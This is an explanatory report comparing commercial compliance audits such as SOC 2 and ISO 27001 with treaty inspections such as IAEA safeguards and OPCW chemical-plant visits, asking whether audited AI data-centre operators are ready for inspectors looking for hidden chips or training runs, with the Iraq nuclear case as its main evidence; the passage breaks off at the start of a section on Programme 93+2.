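# Compliance Audits and Treaty Verification: Whether Being Audited Prepares AI Firms for Inspectors Who Look for Hidden Activity

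## What a compliance audit checks and what a treaty inspection checks

A compliance audit checks whether a company's controls (its rules, procedures and technical safeguards) meet a published framework. The company being audited, the auditee, usually commissions it, and businesses use audits to decide whether they can rely on a supplier. Treaty verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an international agreement. Governments use it because the other party may be a rival with reasons to cheat.

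If governments agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence, the companies that own AI data centres would face treaty inspections as well as compliance audits. No agreement yet sends international inspectors into these data centres, though researchers have proposed some that would. Auditors already visit the companies all year round, especially the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, 2026) announced audit reports on 188 Amazon Web Services (AWS) services for the twelve months to March 31, 2026. Microsoft sorts the audit documents for its Azure cloud into folders for international (ISO) certificates, SOC reports, payment-card standards, health care, the US government's FedRAMP programme and a range of defence and tax rules.

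A company that passes many audits a year may be prepared for treaty inspectors, but the comparison may also be misleading, or audits and inspections may differ only in degree. The answer depends largely on what each kind of check is meant to find, which is easiest to see by following one of each from beginning to end.

### A SOC 2 examination, step by step

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), and accounting firms carry out the audits. SOC 2's predecessor, SAS 70, dated from 1992 and concerned suppliers whose controls could affect a customer's financial statements. The security executive Lenny Zeltser recounts in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that by the late 2000s suppliers were advertising their SAS 70 reports as proof of security, although the supplier chose which controls went into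 the report and the auditor looked only at those. With SOC 2, the AICPA prescribed the criteria and required a signed statement from management.

Management still makes most of the important decisions before the auditor starts. KPMG, an accounting firm that sells these examinations, lists them in *SOC2* (2025): which services and systems to cover, which categories of criteria to apply, which of two types of report to order, what period to examine and how to treat subcontractors. Of the five categories, security is included in every report, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. Chris Halterman, who chaired the AICPA's task force on the criteria, gave much the same account in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), and noted that the profession had no accepted minimum for the period a report must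 cover.

For example, OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, which its auditor Schellman dated May 26, 2026, covers only one of the compliance software company's products, a program that helps other companies prepare for audits. Management chose to include security, availability and confidentiality but not the other two categories. Such limits are ordinary practice. The audit firm Sensiba explains in *SOC 2 Scope* that a company may leave out whole services but may not cherry-pick within a service it includes, and that the auditor judges whether the boundary is appropriate and fairly presented.

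For AI, where the boundary falls can matter a good deal. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024) is a shorter public document based on the same criteria. In it, management took responsibility for describing the system's boundaries and selecting the categories. Management included Amazon Bedrock, the service through which customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies, but excluded the models themselves from the controls the report describes. A reader could learn from the report that AWS runs the service securely, but not what the models can do or how they were trained.

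The company also picks and pays the accounting firm. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* page names Ernst & Young and Coalfire as its auditors. First-time clients often begin with a readiness assessment, which KPMG recommends, to find gaps before the examination. With good preparation, an engagement can take as little as twelve weeks, and the report usually follows 30 to 45 days after the end of the period. Zeltser worries that auditors win repeat business by working fast and keeping clients happy, and he knows of no firm that has faced discipline for a lax examination. This is one practitioner's observation, and research on auditor independence is more direct evidence about these incentives. Separately, the AICPA has announced that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of compliance services.

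Next, the company writes a description of its system and signs what auditors call a management assertion. OneTrust's managers confirmed in theirs, "to the best of our knowledge and belief", that the description was accurate and that the controls were suitably designed and had worked throughout the year. Management must also give the auditor written representations about the completeness of the information it supplied, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The auditor therefore gives an opinion on an account that the company has already written and signed.

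Schellman's staff then tested the controls through inquiry (asking employees how a control works), observation (watching it work) and inspection (reading records, settings and logs). The first control in OneTrust's table requires new employees to acknowledge the staff handbook, and the first step in testing it was to ask one of OneTrust's security analysts about it. When a control operates many times a year, the auditor tests a sample. Schellman used professional judgement to decide how many items to examine. Whenever possible, it drew them from lists generated by OneTrust's systems, to make sure the population was complete before sampling. It also tested some of those lists for accuracy and completeness.

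In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls, as designed, could meet the criteria on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the opinion also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and a table lists the tests and their results. Large cloud providers produce Type 2 reports more or less continuously. Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview* describes a rolling twelve-month period for Azure, with new reports for periods ending in March and September and quarterly "bridge letters" to cover the months in between.

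The auditor's conclusion carries "reasonable" assurance, a level of confidence expressly short of absolute. Schellman cautioned that any system of internal control has limits, including human error and the circumvention of controls. When a test finds a deviation, the auditor records it in the results table, the reader weighs it against other controls, and management may include a reply. The auditor qualifies the opinion only if the problem is serious enough.

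### Subcontractors and readers

OneTrust runs its product on AWS, but Schellman did not test AWS's controls. Schellman used the carve-out method, in which the auditor leaves out a subcontractor's controls and gives an opinion that holds only if those controls also worked. The alternative is the inclusive method, in which the auditor tests the subcontractor's controls and includes the results in the same report. Most SOC 2 reports use the carve-out method, according to Sensiba.

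Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that when a subcontractor is carved out, the auditor must still decide whether the company's own monitoring of it is adequate. OneTrust's monitoring includes reading AWS's audit reports at least once a year. A OneTrust customer concerned about the physical servers therefore relies on Schellman's view of how OneTrust reads the work of AWS's auditor. An AI developer that rents its computing power and carves out the provider would likewise have a report that does not cover the chips.

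A company can choose a broader examination than SOC 2, though SOC 2 does not require it to. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a SOC for Cybersecurity examination generally covers an organisation's whole cybersecurity programme, and management is responsible for every control in it, including those that third parties operate.

The finished report is intended only for customers, business partners, prospective customers and regulators who know enough about the system to interpret the results. Access is restricted because, as Halterman explained in the Journal of Accountancy, a reader without that knowledge may misunderstand what the auditor has concluded. Bajwa and colleagues direct AWS customers to a sign-in portal for the SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, and say that only the SOC 3 report is open to everyone. But the restriction can be applied loosely.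 OneTrust has its report on its website, although the cover forbids unauthorised distribution.

The AICPA's standards board published drafts of revised attestation rules in February and March 2026 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026), and KPMG expects new criteria that take account of AI. Tevora (2026), a security consultancy, found that the 2017 criteria were still in force as of August 2026, with guidance last revised in 2022.

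### ISO 27001

The other audit that cloud customers ask for most often is certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for the policies, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its information security. A certification body, hired by the company, normally grants the certificate for three years and returns each year for a shorter surveillance audit. The company drafts the two documents that determine what the certificate means, though the auditor can reject a weak justification for leaving out a control. The scope statement lists the services, departments and sites covered. The statement of applicability records which of the standard's reference controls (93 in the 2022 edition) the company applies, which it leaves out and why. Certificates under other management standards work in a similar way. For example, Google Cloud's spring 2026 quality-management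 certificate limits its scope by reference to the company's own implementation manual.

### Verification in outline: the nuclear case

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, operates the longest-running system of international inspection. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA "safeguards", a system of accounting and inspection, to show that they are keeping the promise. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes the procedure in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

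A treaty inspection begins with a declaration, the state's formal list of what the agreement covers. The state reports its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. It cannot choose what to include, because the treaty requires safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. A government cannot submit one reactor for inspection and exclude the rest, as OneTrust could exclude its other products, and any omission is itself a violation.

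Routine inspections follow, in which IAEA inspectors visit declared sites under standing rules that set how often they come and how much they verify. An attachment to the agreement details the arrangements for each facility, including which places inside it inspectors may routinely enter. Under the model agreement, inspectors give a week's notice of most visits and a day's notice at sites with the most sensitive material, and they may make some visits unannounced. They must also protect commercial and industrial secrets. At this stage a nuclear inspector's work has much in common with an auditor's, since both compare records with what they find on site and follow up on differences.

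The IAEA then looks beyond what the state has supplied. According to UNIDIR, its analysts test the declared programme for consistency against satellite imagery, scientific publications, the annual reports of nuclear institutes and information from third parties, including intelligence from other governments. Heinonen says the agency depends on such material because finding activity at a clandestine facility usually takes intelligence capabilities, and the IAEA has none of its own. States can also accept an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that the IAEA developed in the 1990s, which gives inspectors more information and access to every part of the fuel cycle from mining to waste.

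When Heinonen wrote, the non-compliance of eight states had come before the IAEA's governing board, and none of them had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. This supports only limited conclusions, because the Protocol's model text dates from 1997, after the agency had dealt with Iraq, and a state with something to hide has a reason not to volunteer for wider access.

Inspectors finish by classing any inconsistency as a discrepancy or, if it is more serious, an anomaly. A mismatch between a facility's records and an inspector's observations is a discrepancy. If it involves a "significant quantity" of material, it becomes a possible anomaly and goes to the IAEA's Director General. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which it might be possible to make a bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Refusing access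 to inspectors also counts as an anomaly, as does a satellite image that suggests an unreported facility. In every case the state first has a chance to explain.

If the state's explanation is not satisfactory, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board can call on the state to correct the problem, suspend technical assistance, demand the return of equipment and report the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's statute directs the Board to report non-compliance, but the model safeguards agreement provides only that it "may" do so, and UNIDIR concludes that in practice the Board chooses whether to report. The agency decides only whether a state has met its safeguards obligations, and has no authority to rule on the state's compliance with the NPT as a whole.

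Other treaties arrange these stages differently. Under the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side judged the other's conduct itself, with no agency between them. Each used inspections and its national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence that a state operates itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit any site, declared or not, at the request of a member that suspects a violation.

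### Correctness and completeness

The IAEA has the right and the duty to verify that a state's nuclear declaration is correct, meaning what it contains is true, and complete, meaning it contains everything it should. A declaration can be correct but incomplete, as Iraq's was before 1991, when inspectors were visiting its declared sites while it ran a weapons programme elsewhere.

The same distinction applies to computing. Suppose an agreement required each state to declare every data centre above a certain capacity, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity). If a state declared three, inspectors could test correctness by visiting them and counting chips. To test completeness, they would have to find out whether the state had a fourth, which they could not learn by counting chips at the declared sites.

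Auditors also use the word "completeness", but in Schellman's audit of OneTrust it applied only inside a boundary that management had drawn. Schellman took system-generated lists from OneTrust partly to make sure that no items were missing before it drew its samples, and OneTrust's managers took responsibility for the completeness of their description. If the company had also run a second system with its own staff and logs and left it out of scope, the auditor would have had no duty to look for it, and the omission would have broken no rule as long as the description was fair about what it covered. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the equivalent would be undeclared activity, which the agreement covers but the party has left out of its declaration.

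### The two side by side

The table compares an idealized compliance audit, based on SOC 2, with idealized treaty verification, based mostly on nuclear safeguards.

| | Compliance audit | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The auditee's management, within the framework's rules | The agreement, for everything it covers |
| Who chooses and pays the checker | The auditee | An international body that its member states fund, or the other party to the treaty |
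| Notice | Weeks or months; the auditee picks the period | Days or hours for most visits, none for some |
| Right to go elsewhere | None beyond the agreed scope | Some, under an Additional Protocol or by challenge inspection |
| Presumption about honesty | The auditor tests management's signed account, with professional scepticism | The declaration may be false or leave something out |
| Reader of the result | Customers, partners and regulators who know the system | Member states, through a governing board, or the other party |
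| Consequence of failure | A recorded exception or qualified opinion, and perhaps lost business | A demand for correction, loss of assistance, referral to the Security Council |

Real regimes mix features of audits and inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have what UNIDIR calls voluntary offer agreements, under which each state decides which civilian facilities to open to the IAEA, much as a company decides which products go into a SOC 2 report. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, have agreements that apply only to specified items. Some audits leave the auditee less discretion. Cloud providers that want to sell to US federal agencies have to meet security requirements that the government sets through FedRAMP, and Microsoft's FedRAMP documents include reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

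## The case that audits prepare firms for treaty inspection

The case that audits prepare firms for inspection starts from the overlap between an auditor's work and a treaty inspector's routine visit to a declared site. A company that passes several audits a year already keeps many of the records an inspector would ask for, and employs people who can find them. Inspecting it should therefore take less time, disrupt less work and put fewer secrets at risk, and governments could begin inspections sooner than if both sides had to start from nothing. In its strongest form, the argument covers only visits to data centres that a state has declared, not the search for hidden ones.

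This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers hold parts of it, but none of those named below argues all the way from SOC 2 or ISO 27001 to a treaty.

### Who holds parts of it

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) comes closest to making this case. It proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls on AI chips, should inspect data centres holding exported chips, either itself or through auditors it accredits. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could use these checks to test methods for later international agreements on AI.

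*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, suggests possible auditors, including testing companies such as SGS and TÜV and the "Big Four" accounting firms. Ernst & Young, one of the four, already audits Google Cloud. The importer would hire the auditor, much as a company hires one for SOC 2, but BIS would approve the audit plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out.

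Other writers point to equipment that data centres already have. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to monitor chips entering and leaving, if the parties to an agreement could watch them jointly. Cameras are also standard inside data centres, but inspectors would more likely install their own there. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require tamper-proof cameras, and according to its commentary, there is plenty of precedent for governments continuously monitoring private commercial facilities.

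There is also a general argument for starting early. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an initial, incomplete verification system for AI, with authorities and precedents that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists audits by people as one of four ways to verify what AI developers do. Because verification built into chips would take years to spread, the board suggests beginning with self-reporting and with activity logs that cryptography makes hard to falsify.

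### What carries over

The table lists practices that an audited data-centre operator is likely to have. The savings are inferences from how inspections work, because nobody has yet measured them at a data centre.

| Existing practice | How it could save an inspector time |
|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Gives the expected number of chips and their serial numbers, so the inspector can draw a random sample before arriving |
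| Access logs | Show who entered a server hall and when, which narrows down the people to interview and the footage to watch |
| Change records | Explain why a chip has moved, failed or left the building since the last declaration |
| Cameras | Cover the periods between visits, once the inspector has reason to trust the footage |
| Escorted visits | Supply badges, safety rules and trained escorts, so nobody has to work these out at the gate |
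| Confidentiality terms | Offer a first draft of what an inspector may copy, keep and report |
| Staff used to evidence requests | Know which system holds a record and who can explain it |

The inspection Avellar and Grunewald describe depends heavily on such material. Before the visit, the company hands over an inventory with serial numbers, a floor or rack plan, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the employees who will escort the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory and take photographs. Their report lists any discrepancies and the company's explanations for them.

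Inspectors need a good inventory because they can confirm that the right chips are present only if they know which chips should be there. BIS's export records show cumulative shipments, not what is in a building today, and its general record-keeping rule does not require companies to keep inventory logs. Inspectors also need records of changes because chips break and are replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 12,000 chips would replace about 54 a year for ordinary reasons, and without records an inspector would have to investigate each one.

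However, all of this material comes from the company, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chips' owner. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment works and examine the labels for tampering.

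Attestation would be a stronger test. In attestation, a powered-on chip uses a cryptographic key to prove its identity. According to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, this already exists and lets an operator prove to an outsider that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates.

### A routine inspection of a US chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest working model, because inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited private companies under the treaty since the late 1990s. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, "especially for industry participation".

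The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those that pose the highest risk, including chemicals that states have used as weapons, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Schedule 2 lies between them and includes immediate precursors of chemical weapons. The inspection described here is of a Schedule 2 plant, which usually means one that has made, processed or consumed more than 10 metric tons of a listed chemical in any of the past three years. The company has already declared this activity to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles these inspections, tells companies what to expect in its *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*.

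Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 716.5 Notification, duration and frequency of inspections*, the OPCW must notify the US government at least 48 hours before its team reaches the plant, or 120 hours for Schedule 3 plants. The State Department then has about six hours to send the company written notice. BIS asks the company to consent and seeks a warrant if it has not agreed within four hours. A company that chooses its own SOC 2 period months ahead would find this unfamiliar.

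**Host team.** BIS sends a team to escort the inspectors and lead the visit on the government's behalf. An advance group can arrive a day or two after the OPCW's notification and help the company prepare its records and presentation, free of charge. This help resembles the readiness assessment that often comes before a first SOC 2 examination. But the host team's leader also mediates between the company and the inspectors and decides whether the inspectors' requests are reasonable, which no government official does in an ordinary commercial audit.

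**Briefing and plan.** The company first gives a presentation of up to three hours, which does not count towards the inspection time. It covers the layout, the boundary of the declared site, safety rules, production processes and any scheduled chemicals present, whether declared or not. The two sides then discuss an inspection plan, which the company may propose. An audited firm would recognise both steps because it is used to describing its systems and agreeing on a programme of tests.

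**Orientation tour.** The inspectors next tour the whole declared plant site, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls a "windshield" tour. According to BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, the tour should include plants on the site that the company did not have to declare, and the company should explain what each building is for. The company also has to show, with official documents, that the site boundary follows the legal definition, which depends mainly on who controls operations. A SOC 2 client would find the tour itself familiar, but it can leave a neighbouring service out of the audit's scope and would not expect to account for it.

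During a physical inspection, inspectors follow the process through storage areas, reaction vessels, control equipment and waste treatment. *15 C.F.R. Part 716* (2006) also lets them take photographs, interview staff, collect samples under set conditions and look at other parts of the site to clear up an ambiguity. Auditors also use observation and interviews.

One aim of the visit is to verify that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals at the site, and the company must help to show this, which is an unfamiliar task. BIS advises companies to point out that the site lacks features such as blast protection, emergency shelters or armed guards, or to explain why it has them.

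**Records check.** This is the step an audited firm would know best. The inspectors ask for a "material balance" covering the three previous years and the current year to date. For production, the sum is:

opening inventory + amount produced = transfers + closing inventory

Inspectors trace the annual figures back to individual batch records that they select themselves, and the company explains any discrepancy, such as one caused by waste or material left in drums. The same check would work for chips. If a data centre began the year with 10,000, received 2,000 and removed 500, it should have 11,500 at the end, and an inspector who could account for only 11,300 would ask about the other 200.

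Commercial audits already play a small part in this step. BIS's handbook lists ISO documents, licences and tax records among the papers that can confirm a plant's name, address and ownership. Inspectors still have to check for themselves what the plant produces.

**Protection of business secrets.** Throughout the visit, the company and the host team follow rules, known in arms control as managed access, that let them protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. They can black out irrelevant entries in records, cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, plan routes around particular areas or limit how many inspectors enter a room. Records stay on site unless the company agrees otherwise. The company has to identify its secrets in advance, because BIS will not treat information as confidential unless the company has said that it is.

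Audited firms are used to confidentiality agreements and redacted documents. They have less reason to practise hiding a machine from someone inspecting the room, because the auditors they hire work under contract to them. Before a treaty inspection, a data centre would also have to work out what an inspector could infer from an uncovered rack, a cable layout or a power reading.

A Schedule 2 inspection lasts at most 96 hours, unless the inspectors and the host team agree to extend it. A plant can have no more than two a year. Within 24 hours of the inspection's end, the inspectors review their written preliminary findings with the host team and the company. The OPCW sends its final report to the US government about two weeks after the team returns. BIS forwards it to the company, which can submit comments, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

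An OPCW inspection gives companies a chance to correct errors and comment, which would be familiar to those that have replied to an auditor's exceptions. But the OPCW doesn't give a pass or fail grade or a certificate that the company can show its customers. The company also has to report the inspection's costs to BIS within 90 days.

### Trial audits of data centres

Data centres have no equivalent of this procedure yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes developing one through trials. Companies would first report their large data centres and training runs to their own government. Auditors would later receive anonymised reports of how the largest sites were using their chips, and regulators might eventually inspect those sites. An international agency would build up in five phases, ending with trial audits and inspections of data centres.

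Belfield would confine these visits to the largest clusters. Inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the features used for remote monitoring. He expects progress to be slow because it was slow at the IAEA. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

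*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also calls for pilot programmes, which could be voluntary commitments by companies or joint work with government AI safety institutes. A trial at a volunteer's data centre would mainly test whether a declaration was correct, not whether it left anything out.

Simple visits need not cost much. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which would cover a count and a spot check but hardly four days of the work the OPCW does at a chemical plant.

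*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection and on-site auditing as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive, cannot provide continuous monitoring and are not yet feasible at the highest assurance levels.

### Skills, records and willingness

The claim that audits prepare a firm for inspection can mean that they teach its staff useful skills, leave it with useful records, or make it more willing to accept inspectors. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a firm could easily have excellent records but be unwilling to show them to a foreign official.

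Most of the available testimony about skills comes from companies that sell audits. Plante Moran's *SOC 2 for data center compliance* (2025) claims that the process forces data-centre teams to define roles and tighten controls. Schellman, OneTrust's auditor, advertises that it works with seven of the ten largest US data-centre operators and that regulators can treat SOC reports as "actual proof". Neither firm compares audited operators with unaudited ones.

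A fair test would be to run mock inspections at similar data centres with different audit histories. Observers could measure how long staff took to produce a requested record, count the errors and note whether anyone disclosed something the company had meant to protect. General experience with audits would probably not be enough, since BIS still publishes a handbook for chemical companies and offers to send a team to help them prepare.

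The skills of a company's staff could matter more in AI inspections than in chemical ones, because AI inspectors may be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate with few specialists would depend more on company staff to explain their systems clearly, though it would also be easier to mislead.

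The claim about records is the easiest to test, because an inspector could compare an audited operator's inventory with a physical count and the manufacturer's shipping data. The records would also have to cover what inspectors need to know, and a company can have years of good evidence about who logged in to a system but little about what its chips were computing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other widely used standards to find where their assumptions do not hold at data centres that train frontier models.

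If an agreement limited computing power, inspectors would need records of use as well as ownership. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers calculate each customer's total from allocation logs and billing records:

computing used = peak speed per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. A thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, would perform about 10^24 operations. Billing records should reliably show the time and the number of chips, because customers pay for both. Utilisation is easier to get wrong. If the provider reported 40% and the true figure was 80%, the customer used twice as much computing as reported. A trial could show how closely an audited provider's figures match an independent measurement, such as one based on power use.

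The claim that audits make firms more willing to accept inspection has the least support. TechTarget reports that data centres with several certifications go through several outside audits a year, so their managers may come to see another inspection as routine. But they accept those audits largely because customers ask for them, and a treaty inspection would bring in no sales. Familiarity can also make a company more aware of what it could lose. Belfield recalls that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about its trade secrets. A better test would be to ask heavily audited and lightly audited operators to host a trial inspection that they were free to refuse, then compare how many agreed and what conditions they set.

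## The case that the comparison misleads

A company can pass every audit it commissions and still be hiding something. The argument that the comparison misleads has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An auditor tests a description that the firm has supplied.
2. A firm that is breaking an agreement leaves the violation out of the description.
3. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the firm has no hidden activity, however carefully the auditor worked.

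Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is running a forbidden data centre. If 97% of honest companies and 95% of companies with a hidden data centre receive clean reports, a clean report should lower the government's estimate only to about 9.8%. These figures are invented, but any two rates that close together would give a similar result. To learn more, the government needs a check that violators usually fail.

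The second premise does not hold for every violation. If a company used the chips in a declared data centre for a forbidden training run, for example, its own records might reveal the violation. The argument is strongest when the violation happens elsewhere, with separate staff and supplies. The main evidence for the argument comes from Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme of the 1980s.

### What inspectors checked in Iraq before 1991

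As a member of the NPT, Iraq was required to declare all its nuclear material. Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's inspections there, describes the earlier routine in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the US national laboratory PNNL. Inspectors visited twice a year, in April and November, and had access to four locations at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad. Iraq gave them design information about those facilities and accounts of the nuclear material in them. The inspections did not cover most of the buildings on the site.

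The IAEA's method was accountancy, which Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) describe in detail in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*. Each facility had one or more "material balance areas", zones with their own accounts, and the IAEA had to state how much material was unaccounted for in each. This calculation resembles the material balance that OPCW inspectors check at a chemical plant. Inspectors tested the figures by counting and measuring items and sending samples to a laboratory. Seals and surveillance cameras helped cover the time between visits. The IAEA aimed to detect the removal of one significant quantity before a state could turn it into weapons material, which meant within a month for separated plutonium and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

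The designers of this system assumed that a state building a bomb would have secret facilities, but they expected material to pass between those and the declared ones, which would leave a gap or a surplus in the accounts. They also recognised that a state might build an entire programme with no such links. According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA thought that inspectors using the methods of the time would have nothing to observe in that case. It also thought that governments would never accept an "international police organization" roaming around their territory. The IAEA expected any government whose intelligence service found signs of a secret programme to pass them on.

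Iraq's programme needed little from its declared stocks. It had bought uranium from Portugal, Niger and Brazil and extracted more from phosphate ore at a fertiliser plant. Its enrichment plants could therefore run without the reactor fuel that inspectors were counting, and the accounts could balance even if they did.

In its annual statement for 1986, the IAEA said it had detected no anomaly that would indicate diversion, and considered it reasonable to conclude that material under its safeguards had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. The statement covered all the countries the agency inspected, and nothing found later in Iraq contradicts it. But the conclusion applied only to material under safeguards, so someone who wanted to know whether Iraq was building a bomb could easily have read too much into it.

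### What inspectors found after the war

In April 1991, the UN Security Council set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire in Resolution 687. The Council asked the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities, remove or destroy anything related to weapons, and monitor the country afterwards. The agency formed an Action Team to do this. Dillon and Baute, who each led the team at some point, recount its work in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*.

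Iraq first declared that it had nothing relevant. The IAEA asked for another declaration, since Iraq obviously had a research centre and highly enriched uranium. The second declaration listed the known assets fairly accurately but left out the sites that Iraq had built specifically for its weapons programme. When the team made its first inspection at Tuwaitha in May, bombing had destroyed many of the technical facilities, but the highly enriched fuel for the two research reactors appeared to be intact. Iraq would have passed a check of the second declaration against that fuel.

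On the second inspection, the team went to an army barracks because overhead images from other governments suggested that Iraq was hiding enrichment equipment there. Iraq obstructed the visit. In July, after the IAEA's Director General visited Baghdad, Iraq admitted to working on several methods of enriching uranium but still denied that it wanted a weapon.

The proof came in September, when inspectors arrived unannounced at buildings in central Baghdad, again acting on information from other governments. In one they found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the papers by force and returned them early the next morning with some missing, but the inspectors had hidden a few documents on themselves. One was a progress report for the first half of 1990, which identified a plant called Al Atheer as the place where Iraq meant to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

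The programme had cost more than $3 billion. Two unfinished plants would together have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one weapon. Inspectors did not learn how far Iraq had got with weapon design, or where its centrifuge project had really been, until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the minister who had supervised the programme, left the country and Iraq hurried to disclose what he might reveal. Iraq eventually replaced a 74-page declaration of its past work with one of more than 2,000 pages.

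One of Iraq's 1995 admissions complicates the argument. After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash project to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a first weapon from it. Accountancy could have exposed this, because inspectors would eventually have noticed that the fuel was gone. But they visited only in April and November, so Iraq would have had months to work between counts. The checks on declared material had some value, even in Iraq, but they were slow.

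### Rights that ordinary inspectors lacked

Baute told PNNL that the Action Team worked in "dream conditions". It could go anywhere in Iraq at any time without notice, talk to anyone it needed to, demand any document and use any technology it found useful. Ordinary inspectors could make routine visits only to agreed points in declared facilities. In principle, the IAEA could also ask for a "special inspection" at an undeclared location after consulting the state, but before the war it had no specific information about where to ask for one.

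Dillon and Baute call the team's rights of access "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede". Iraq had accepted them after losing a war. Even with these rights, the team still depended on other governments' intelligence and on a minister's departure.

Experts disagree about whether the fault before 1991 lay in the rules or in how the IAEA applied them. Dillon and Baute blame a fundamental weakness in the system and defend the staff who carried it out. Both men worked for the agency, so they had reason to prefer this explanation. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the IAEA for nearly three decades, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency had always had the legal authority to look for undeclared material. In practice, it concentrated on what states had declared. Iraq is relevant to audits because,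 on either account, inspectors could do the work expected of them and still miss Iraq's programme.

More curious inspectors might have found part of Iraq's secret enrichment work. Baute says that Iraq's purchases for its centrifuges in the late 1980s left many traces, some in open sources. Iraq's main enrichment method, which separated uranium with electromagnets, relied almost entirely on domestic work, and hardly anyone outside the core group seems to have known about it. He concludes that only wider inspection rights could have revealed the rest.

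Iraq shows that a large secret programme can exist alongside satisfactory inspections. One case can't show how often this happens, and nobody can count the programmes that inspectors never found. In a smaller case, Romania's post-communist government told the IAEA that the previous regime had broken its safeguards agreement, and the agency's board took note of the violation in 1992.

### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

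In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a reform named for its two-year schedule, which was meant to end in time for the NPT's 1995 review conference. The staff divided the proposed measures into those the agency could adopt at once and those for which it wanted new legal authority.

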